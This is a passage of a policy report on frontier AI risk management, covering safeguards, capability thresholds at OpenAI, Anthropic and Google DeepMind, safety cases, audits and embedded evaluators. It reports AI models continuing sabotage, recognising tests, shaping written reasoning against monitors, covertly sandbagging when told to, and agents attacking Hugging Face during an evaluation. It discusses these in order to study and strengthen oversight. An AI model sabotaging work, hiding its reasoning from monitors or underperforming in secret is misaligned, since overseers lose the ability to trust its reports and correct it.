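Supporters of safeguards reply that delaying misuse is valuable. AISI accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly. But strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability before attackers can easily use it. During that time, software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare.

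Suppose a new capability would do 12 units of harm a year if everyone could use it. Keeping it from attackers for four months prevents 4 units, even if they have full access afterwards. If defenders use the time to halve the harm that follows, the delay also saves 6 units a year from then on. This benefit can recur with each new capability as long as open models stay behind. Its size depends on how quickly defenders can act. Four months is long enough to patch many software flaws but short for building a country's defences against a new disease.

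Added cost has a similar value, but mainly against some attackers. A price of $14,000 could stop a lone amateur, while a criminal group that expects a large ransom might treat it as a business expense. The price can also collapse once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because the next attacker needs little more than a web search, as in AISI's ten-minute test. A company that hosts its own model can then block the technique. It may also ban accounts that keep trying, so even a safeguard that eventually fails can give the company time to notice an attacker.

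### Training against misaligned behaviour

All these tests concern misuse, where a skilled tester can play the part of the person misusing the model. Providers also train models not to cause harm on their own initiative, for example by secretly sabotaging a task. If a model behaves badly less often in tests after this training, it may only have become better at recognising tests.

AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage AI safety research, and OpenAI summarises the results. AISI found no confirmed sabotage when Sol worked normally. When Sol was placed partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and half that of GPT-5.4. Sol showed awareness of being tested in 9% of these runs. Excluding them would raise the rate only to about 1.1%, even if Sol hadn't continued the sabotage in any of them. A larger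 uncertainty is that Sol may have recognised the test in other runs without showing it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. Sol's output mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that its output mentioned them less often.

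Developers can reduce the problem by testing models on material from real use, since a model has less reason to treat a real conversation as a test. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final response to each, and counted the violations of its content policies. It predicted, for instance, 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 responses. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. But the method works best for behaviour that is fairly common. Even if 100,000 conversations contained no sabotage, the upper bound on its rate would be 3 in 100,000, and ordinary chats give a model few opportunities for sabotage.

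Another approach is to test how well the model is monitored. Testers check whether a model can carry out an unwanted action unnoticed during a legitimate task, and how often a monitor catches it. This is closer to testing a misuse filter, because the result doesn't depend on the model choosing to behave well. AISI found that monitors remained effective when they could read Sol's written reasoning, but were much less reliable when they saw only its actions. Monitors that read the reasoning depend on Sol continuing to write down what it is doing. AISI found that Sol could control its written reasoning to some extent, but not currently enough to defeat these monitors.

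## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Safeguards leave some risk, and a provider has to decide whether to release the model anyway. An aviation regulator can compare an estimate of risk with a fixed limit, but the EU rules contain no such limit, and estimates for AI would often be too uncertain to compare with one. Developers instead rely mainly on capability thresholds. They describe abilities that would make a model dangerous, decide in advance which safeguards each ability requires, and test for those abilities. METR proposed company policies of this kind in 2023, and a company first piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

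### What the Code requires of the decision

The Code calls these thresholds risk tiers, and Measure 4.1 sets three conditions for them. Tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, though they may also take account of propensities or risk estimates. Each risk must also have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For a risk outside the four specified ones, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

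The provider writes its own risk tiers. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires it to justify how those tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The provider must give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, but the Code contains no tiers with which the Office could compare the provider's.

The safety margin has to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and improvements in the model after testing. Suppose a provider sets a tier at a score of 60% on a hacking test. It expects the model to gain 7 points before the next full assessment, and believes that a skilled attacker could get 8 points more out of the model than its own testers did. The provider should then treat the model as having reached the tier when it scores 45%. It would need a further allowance for failing safeguards, which a capability score does not measure. The Code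 requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no formula for calculating it.

Measure 4.2 bars a provider from proceeding with the development, use or release of a model if the risk is unacceptable. The ban also applies if the provider can foresee that a risk acceptable today will soon become unacceptable, and the provider must then act before going further.

Tiers make the decision more orderly by setting out which safeguards a provider should add at each tier. They don't establish how much risk remains afterwards or why that amount is tolerable, which is the hardest part of the decision. In the invented example at the start of this report, safeguards cut a risk from 12 units to 5. A provider that had installed every safeguard on its list would still need a reason to accept the remaining 5 units.

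OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the European and Californian rules. Under this framework, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable by considering the scale and probability of harm and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Whether a model has reached a threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework defines severe harm with figures close to those in Californian law, but sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

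### Thresholds at three developers

OpenAI also has an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, with two thresholds called High and Critical. For biology and cyber, these correspond to the second and third tiers in OpenAI's governance framework. The table takes Anthropic's thresholds from the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

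| Developer | Chemical and biological | Cyber | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. Critical: develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Critical: the same, and safeguards during development |
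| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2: significantly helps to make novel weapons that could do far more harm | None in this policy; a separate compliance framework covers cyber | Safeguards matched to the threshold, and an account of the remaining risk in a Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards and a safety case, which an internal body must approve before general release |

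The thresholds measure different things, though they look alike. OpenAI's and Anthropic's describe what a model can help someone do. Google DeepMind's refer to expected harm, so its assessors also need some idea of how many people would try and what damage they would cause. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's even if all three agreed on every test result. All three also use words such as "meaningful", "significant" and "severe", and each company decides for itself what they mean.

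Some tiers are barely developed. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand. That may be right for safety, but the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, as one of the four specified risks, and allows no substitute. Most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. The second includes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", without specifying how often the evasion must work or in how many kinds of test.

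### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had done so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. As a safety margin, OpenAI treats a model in this position as having crossed the threshold, even without direct evidence that it has. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company concluded that Astra did meet the definition of Critical, the first of its models to do so.

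Benchmarks were only part of the evidence. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different known flaw, and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

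OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a similar trial on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in under 12 hours.

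Irregular, an outside company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether this counts as Critical depends on how one reads the definition, which requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert trials covered one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". Someone reading the definition more strictly could have kept Astra at High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which fits the purpose of a safety margin, but the case shows that a threshold that looks precise can still leave much of the decision to the company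 that wrote it.

The designation also puts Astra in the highest cyber tier of OpenAI's framework, because that tier has the same definition as Critical. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI has to define a fourth cyber tier for an ability more dangerous than breaking into many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI released Astra even though the model had crossed the threshold. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, added safeguards, and concluded that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership made the decision. The assessment considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a common system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the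 financial system that costs billions. OpenAI published test results for its safeguards but did not publish a probability for any of the three scenarios.

### High but not Critical in biology

The same system card reports that OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical for biology. OpenAI compared each test score with an indicative threshold, a score it takes as a sign that the model may have the dangerous ability.

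| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that only practitioners have | High | 80% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| Predicting whether a virus shell will assemble | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Predicting the effects of changes to a protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
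| Predicting which coronaviruses can enter cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 |

For the High tests, the table counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this because a model that refuses might have known the answer. On the test of practitioners' knowledge, Astra's raw score of 63.3% was well below the threshold, but counting refusals as correct put it above. As a result, three of the four High tests pointed to High, instead of two.

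Three of the High thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. These scores at least measure what people can do, although the trial of novices described earlier showed that such scores may not translate into laboratory success. The Critical thresholds have no comparable human baseline. For three of the four tests, OpenAI drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting the thresholds was difficult.

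The Critical tests are also new. OpenAI retired two older ones, partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the right answer in the name of a software setting. OpenAI had begun replacing them before it tested Astra, so the change was not a response to a bad result. It expects to change the methods and thresholds again, so a biology rating from 2026 and one from 2027 may rest on different tests with different pass marks.

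A finding that a model is *not* Critical is also reliable only if the model did its best on the tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such covert underperformance reliably. There is no sign that Astra held back on its own initiative in the biology tests. But as models get better at hiding deliberate underperformance, providers have less reason to trust low scores to rule out a tier.

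Anthropic made the same kind of distinction for Claude Opus 5.5, which it found to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Both companies' release decisions rest on the judgements that the safeguards are strong enough for an ability the model has and that the model lacks a more dangerous one. The second judgement can be wrong even if every safeguard works, because the test was too hard or the pass mark too high.

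### Thresholds that depend on competitors

A company can keep the same risk threshold but change what it commits to do when a model crosses it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company explains the risks from its models. One goal is regular oversight of a sample of the data used in the later stages of training, and Anthropic plans to describe this oversight in its Risk Reports.

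The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may not make the world safer, because if its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from companies that take fewer precautions. The argument against it is that a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and under the new policy competition itself can be a reason not to pause. To predict what Anthropic will do at a threshold, outsiders now also need to know how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic thinks it is.

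A marginal-risk clause applies similar reasoning to safeguards, letting a developer relax them because comparable models already create the same risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

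The Code has a similar but narrower rule. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by an average of only about four months, so a model that needs strong protection at release could become exempt within a year.

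Marginal reasoning is often correct for a single decision. If every attacker can switch to an equally good model, a safeguard prevents nothing and still annoys legitimate users. But marginal reasoning causes problems when every developer reasons this way.

### How small additions become a large total

In a hypothetical case, five developers each offer a model that could help a criminal group carry out the same attack. The expected harm is 12 units a year if at least one model is available without safeguards, and zero if none is. When all five lack safeguards, each developer correctly reports a marginal risk of zero, because the other four models would allow the same harm without its own. Yet the five models together are responsible for all 12 units, and adequate safeguards on all five would remove them.

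A moving baseline can have a similar effect. Suppose developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the total risk by no more than 5% over the level created by the models already available. After 20 releases that each add the full 5%, the risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times what it was at the start, even though every developer followed the rule. If they had all measured the increase from the level before the first release, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

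Risks can also add up across models. If 30 models each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 3%. A government might accept the risk from each model but not the combined risk. No provider's assessment includes the combined risk, because each covers only that provider's models.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer limits the decline in safeguards but doesn't stop it. Say two careful developers block 95% of dangerous requests, and a third releases a comparable model that blocks 50%. The first two could drop to 55% and still be more protective. If a fourth developer then releases one that blocks 20%, they could drop to 25%. The least careful developer determines how far the others can drop. The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would probably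 prevent such large drops, but the developer itself judges whether a rise is meaningful.

One remedy is to fix the baseline, as OpenAI already does when it measures how much a model helps novices create biological threats. It compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't look harmless just because last year's models were equally helpful. This protects the measurement of capability but not the decision about safeguards. To protect that decision, someone would have to assess the models together and set a limit for the group. The AI Office is well placed to start, since it receives all signatories' Model Reports, but the Code doesn't require it to combine them.

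### Forecasting the next tier

Under the Code, a provider's framework must include, for each risk with tiers, an estimate of when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers may draw on joint forecasts and surveys. They must state their assumptions and uncertainties. After release, they must use their best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimate.

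Providers can use such a forecast to start work on safeguards in time. Suppose a provider needs six months to build the safeguards for the next tier and sees a 30% chance of reaching that tier within six months. If it waits, it accepts a 30% chance of having a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. It might reasonably wait if the chance were 1%.

OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra Critical on 1 September, only about seven months later. A provider that had expected this step to take 18 months would have been about 11 months behind.

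Forecasts are also one of the few parts of a framework that can be checked against what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If one provider put the chance of reaching the next tier within seven months at 20%, another put it at 70%, and both reached it, their scores would be 0.64 and 0.09. One event is weak evidence, but a regulator that kept forecasts for several risks and providers would gradually learn whose to trust.

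A provider partly controls whether its forecast comes true, because it decides when to train a larger model and whether the evidence is strong enough to declare that a tier has been reached. It can also redefine the tier, after which nobody can score the old forecast. A provider already at the top of its own scale, as OpenAI is for cyber, can't make the required forecast until it has defined the next tier.

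### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

In civil aviation, a failure that would destroy a large aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators interpret as less than about one in a billion per flight hour. They based the figure on past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. Regulators didn't want new aircraft to do worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, divided that rate among them, and got one in a billion for each.

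Aviation regulators started with a total acceptable risk and divided it into shares. A manufacturer can't defend a dangerous part by pointing out that it adds little to the existing risk, because the existing risk already takes up its own share of the total.

Under safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident for a person living near a plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The commission also uses a more practical benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of operating a reactor. If 100 reactors each just met this benchmark, the chance of such an accident in at least one of them would be about 1% a year.

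Copying this approach would have clear advantages for AI. Public authorities would decide how much risk people should bear, rather than the company that wants to sell the model. Two providers with the same estimated risk could no longer reach opposite decisions. A limit on total risk would also deal with the problem of small additions, if regulators found a way to divide that limit among developers.

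The strongest objection is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. In one survey described earlier, the middle half of the forecasts for a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. If a government set a limit of 0.1% on that probability, the forecasters would disagree about whether the world already exceeded it. Aviation's figure rests on decades of flights and on components that engineers can test thousands of times. It also covers equipment failures but not hijackings, which are a better comparison for AI misuse because hijackers study the defences before choosing their method.

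A company under pressure to get its risk estimate below a limit might also adjust its assumptions until the estimate fits. When the estimate is the product of four or five uncertain factors, a small optimistic change to each is enough, and no single change would look dishonest.

Even with a good estimate, a regulator would have to specify how to treat the estimate's uncertainty, and that choice matters as much as the risk limit itself. In the earlier worked example of fraud, the 90% interval ran from about 0.4 million to 15 million euros a year, with a middle value near 2.4 million. Under a limit of 10 million euros a year, the model would pass if the rule applied to the middle value and fail if it applied to the upper end.

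These objections are much weaker for some risks than for others. Fraud and ordinary cybercrime happen often enough for regulators to check estimates against actual losses, so they could learn from a trial limit with little downside. For engineered pandemics or loss of control, a number would at present mostly reflect the opinions of the people who supplied it. Capability tiers are a reasonable substitute for these risks, as long as nobody mistakes them for a limit on risk.

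### Safety cases

When a provider can't quantify the remaining risk, it can still set out its reasoning in a form that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A simple one has a claim, an argument that supports it, evidence for each step of the argument, and answers to possible rebuttals.

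An invented example concerns a filter that blocks questions about making a toxin:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months after release, people without scientific training will not get enough help from this chatbot to make the toxin. |
| Argument | They could ask directly, but the filter blocks such questions. They could try to trick the filter, but this takes more skill or time than they have before the company closes their account. |
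| Evidence | The filter blocked all 3,000 test questions. Ten untrained testers failed to get past it in 200 hours of work. The company closed 48 of 50 test accounts within a day. |
| Rebuttal | An expert could publish a trick that anyone can copy. |
| Answer | The company watches public forums and aims to block new tricks within two days. If it can't, it will switch off answers on the subject. |

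A critic can now point to specific weaknesses in the argument. By the rule in the previous section, 3,000 trials without a failure put the filter's failure rate below 0.1%, but only for questions like those in the test. Ten testers are few compared with the number of people who might try. Two accounts stayed open for more than a day, and their users might be the dangerous ones. The answer to the rebuttal is only a plan, and there is no evidence that the company has ever met its two-day target.

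The claim also covers only untrained people and only six months, so the company has to make a new argument when the period ends or if experts become the concern. The justification the Code requires in a Model Report covers much of what a safety case contains. But a provider can meet the requirement without showing how the evidence supports each claim or answering the best arguments against it.

Most safety cases for AI have covered the release of a model. OpenAI extended the idea to training after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls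 this "an aspirational north star" and accepts that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability.

The case would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it from the outside world, and monitors it. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another team member would write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team would have to reply. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom could veto the run. If staff didn't respond to a high-priority alarm within a set time, training would pause automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermined the case would trigger a plan to pause every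 affected run.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi doubted whether this would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

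### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

People who write a safety case know what conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they may look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has raised this objection to safety cases in general.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years,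 and they treated it as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have uncovered the risk of fire and prevented the loss.

An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption, and begin its sixth safety case already convinced that the model is safe. But even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is small, and five models may cover only two years.

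The bias also affects which tests people choose. If a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.19 (0.95 ÷ 0.80). Someone who starts with even odds and sees a model pass five such independent tests should be about 70% confident that it is safe. If a safe model passes a harder test 90% of the time and an unsafe one only 10%, a single pass should take that person from even odds to 90% confidence. A team that wants to fill a document will tend to run the five easy tests, which will make the document look better supported than the one hard test would.

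Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong, and making them short enough for the people who operate the aircraft to read. Leveson proposes that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, find significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have used safety cases so far, and want them to learn more from the established methods of other industries.

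Like Leveson's remedy, OpenAI's dissent report makes looking for failure somebody's job. How well it works will depend on whether the dissenter has enough time and computing power to run hard tests as well as criticise the easy ones. The proposal would also give auditors enough access to check the case. But the dissenter is a colleague of the people who want to continue the run, and the leaders who can veto it are also responsible for the company's progress.

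## Audits and independent evaluators

Outside auditors have less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a company's dissenting employees, but they can judge only what the company lets them see. Some test a model over the internet for a few days, while others work in the developer's offices for months. The question they try to answer also matters, because a company can do well on one while its model remains dangerous.

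Companies do some of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Staff responsible for assurance check how well their colleagues manage risk, much as internal auditors do. They know the company well but depend on it for their salaries. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warns that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. It also notes that pressure to publish internal evaluations can lead a company to examine itself less rigorously.

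### Four questions an audit can answer

An auditor may ask whether a company followed its own framework, whether that framework is adequate, whether the reported test results are correct, or whether the risk is low. An invented company, Alder, shows how the answers can differ.

Alder's framework allows the company to release a model with a standard filter if the model solves fewer than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The testers give the model one attempt at each task, and it solves 38. Alder's safety committee approves the release, and the company sends its report to the regulator on time.

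| Question | What the auditor does | Answer for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Compares the framework with test records, minutes and dates | Yes. It ran the test, and the committee approved the release |
| Are the reported results correct? | Repeats the test with the same settings and checks the scoring | Yes. The model solves 37 tasks in the repeat |
| Is the framework adequate? | Compares the tests, thresholds and safeguards with the risk scenarios | No. The test allows one attempt, but a criminal can make hundreds |
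| Is the risk low? | Estimates what attackers could do with the model and how much harm would follow | No. With ten attempts and better tools, the model solves 81 tasks and can break into a hospital network |

An auditor hired only to check compliance with the framework would correctly give Alder a clean report. The same auditor would fail a company that lost its committee's minutes, even if its model were too weak to hack anything. The number of companies that pass compliance audits is therefore a poor measure of risk. Repeated failures would still matter, because a company that ignores its own rules gives outsiders less reason to trust its other evidence.

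An auditor also needs different things to answer each of the four questions. Documents and interviews may be enough to check compliance, but checking results requires access to the model and the test software. Judging adequacy requires a standard, or at least experts who agree on what good practice is. NTIA points out that evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Estimating risk requires information that no single company has, such as how many attackers would switch to another model.

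Auditors can rarely check everything, even when the question is simple. Suppose Alder's monitoring software raises thousands of alarms about its AI agents, and staff mishandle 2% of them. An auditor who reads 50 alarms chosen at random has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that were mishandled. With 150 alarms, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures don't hold if Alder selects the alarms, because it could leave out the mishandled ones. Auditors therefore benefit from access to the full records, even if they don't have time to read most of them.

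### External evaluation under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory needs no external evaluation for a risk if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one with respect to that risk. It can also proceed without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

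The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a provider could exploit it. If a provider offers two weeks of work, little access and no right to publish, good evaluators may refuse, and the provider can truthfully report that its search failed. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer to tell a shortage of evaluators from a bad offer.

The appendix requires evaluators to test models, but they do not have to check whether the provider followed its framework. The provider still decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At Alder, such evaluators would probably have noticed that one attempt per task was too few, whereas a compliance auditor would have had no reason to examine the number of attempts.

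Even a good external evaluation does not establish how a released product behaves if the product changes after the test. AISI, for example, could not check the repaired version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked, and noted that a company has no obligation to listen to such evaluators. The safeguards may well have been sound, since OpenAI had its own outside testers check the final version.

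### Scoring the evaluators

The Code does not define in detail what makes an external evaluator qualified or independent enough, so the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations took part.

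The proposal scores evaluators on qualification and independence. They should know the relevant field of risk, such as virology or hacking, and have the skills to test models for that risk. They should also be free from managerial, financial or operational influence by the provider. Feedback was positive overall, but participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

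Combining the criteria into a single score is difficult. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, while another gets 6 for each. Both average 6, although the first may depend on the provider for most of its income. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent high skill from offsetting low independence. But a high minimum for independence could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience by working with the few companies that build these models.

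For its July workshop, the AI Office sought participants with a record of high-quality evaluations or influential writing on the subject, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). That brings in the people who know the work best, but some of them could later be scored under the system they helped to shape. The workshop covered evaluators hired by providers, not the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

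Evaluators also have their own rules. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This addresses personal conflicts of interest but not an organisation's interest in being hired again.

A provider can also get a favourable result from honest evaluators by choosing which report to publish. Suppose three evaluators work independently, and each has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so a provider that hired all three and published only the most favourable report would have that chance of presenting a flawed model as clean. A duty to disclose every evaluation would prevent this, but scoring the evaluators would not.

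### Embedded evaluation

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external connection, so they learn little about what happens inside the company. Embedded evaluation is meant to fill this gap by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Banking and nuclear regulators already use on-site inspection.

Evaluators' access matters most for risks from a developer's own use of AI, because ordinary customers never see the internal agents that write its code or run its experiments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI and its partners, recommends that evaluators check at least three things: whether monitoring systems detect harmful actions by internal agents, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and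 whether models remain aligned with human intentions throughout training and use.

In March 2026 METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Both assessments are good evidence that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but they were short and narrow.

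Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who do similar risk assessments. A developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information. Evaluators should work continuously, since a company may change its agents or monitors the week after a fixed-term assessment ends. If the developer doesn't resolve a serious problem, evaluators should be able to take it to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government.

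Apollo Research makes a related proposal for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders would examine intermediate versions of a model, the rewards it received during training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. A model that learned to hide its aims might pass the final test, though earlier versions might have shown the behaviour more openly.

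The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for them to be credible. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators read internal documents. Evaluators may learn trade secrets by accident, and a finding of misconduct could lead to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take out of the building, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. These measures protect the developer, but some also make it harder for evaluators to follow every lead.

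### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. The open letter opposed this kind of relationship. Accenture may still do careful work, but if it writes a harsh report, it could lose the evaluation contract and damage a business partnership. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

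Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that the areas they never reached would not appear in a press release. Other security specialists quoted in the article welcomed the arrangement. Six people can find real faults, as one person did in three weeks, but a lack of findings in areas they had no time to examine would not be evidence that those areas are safe.

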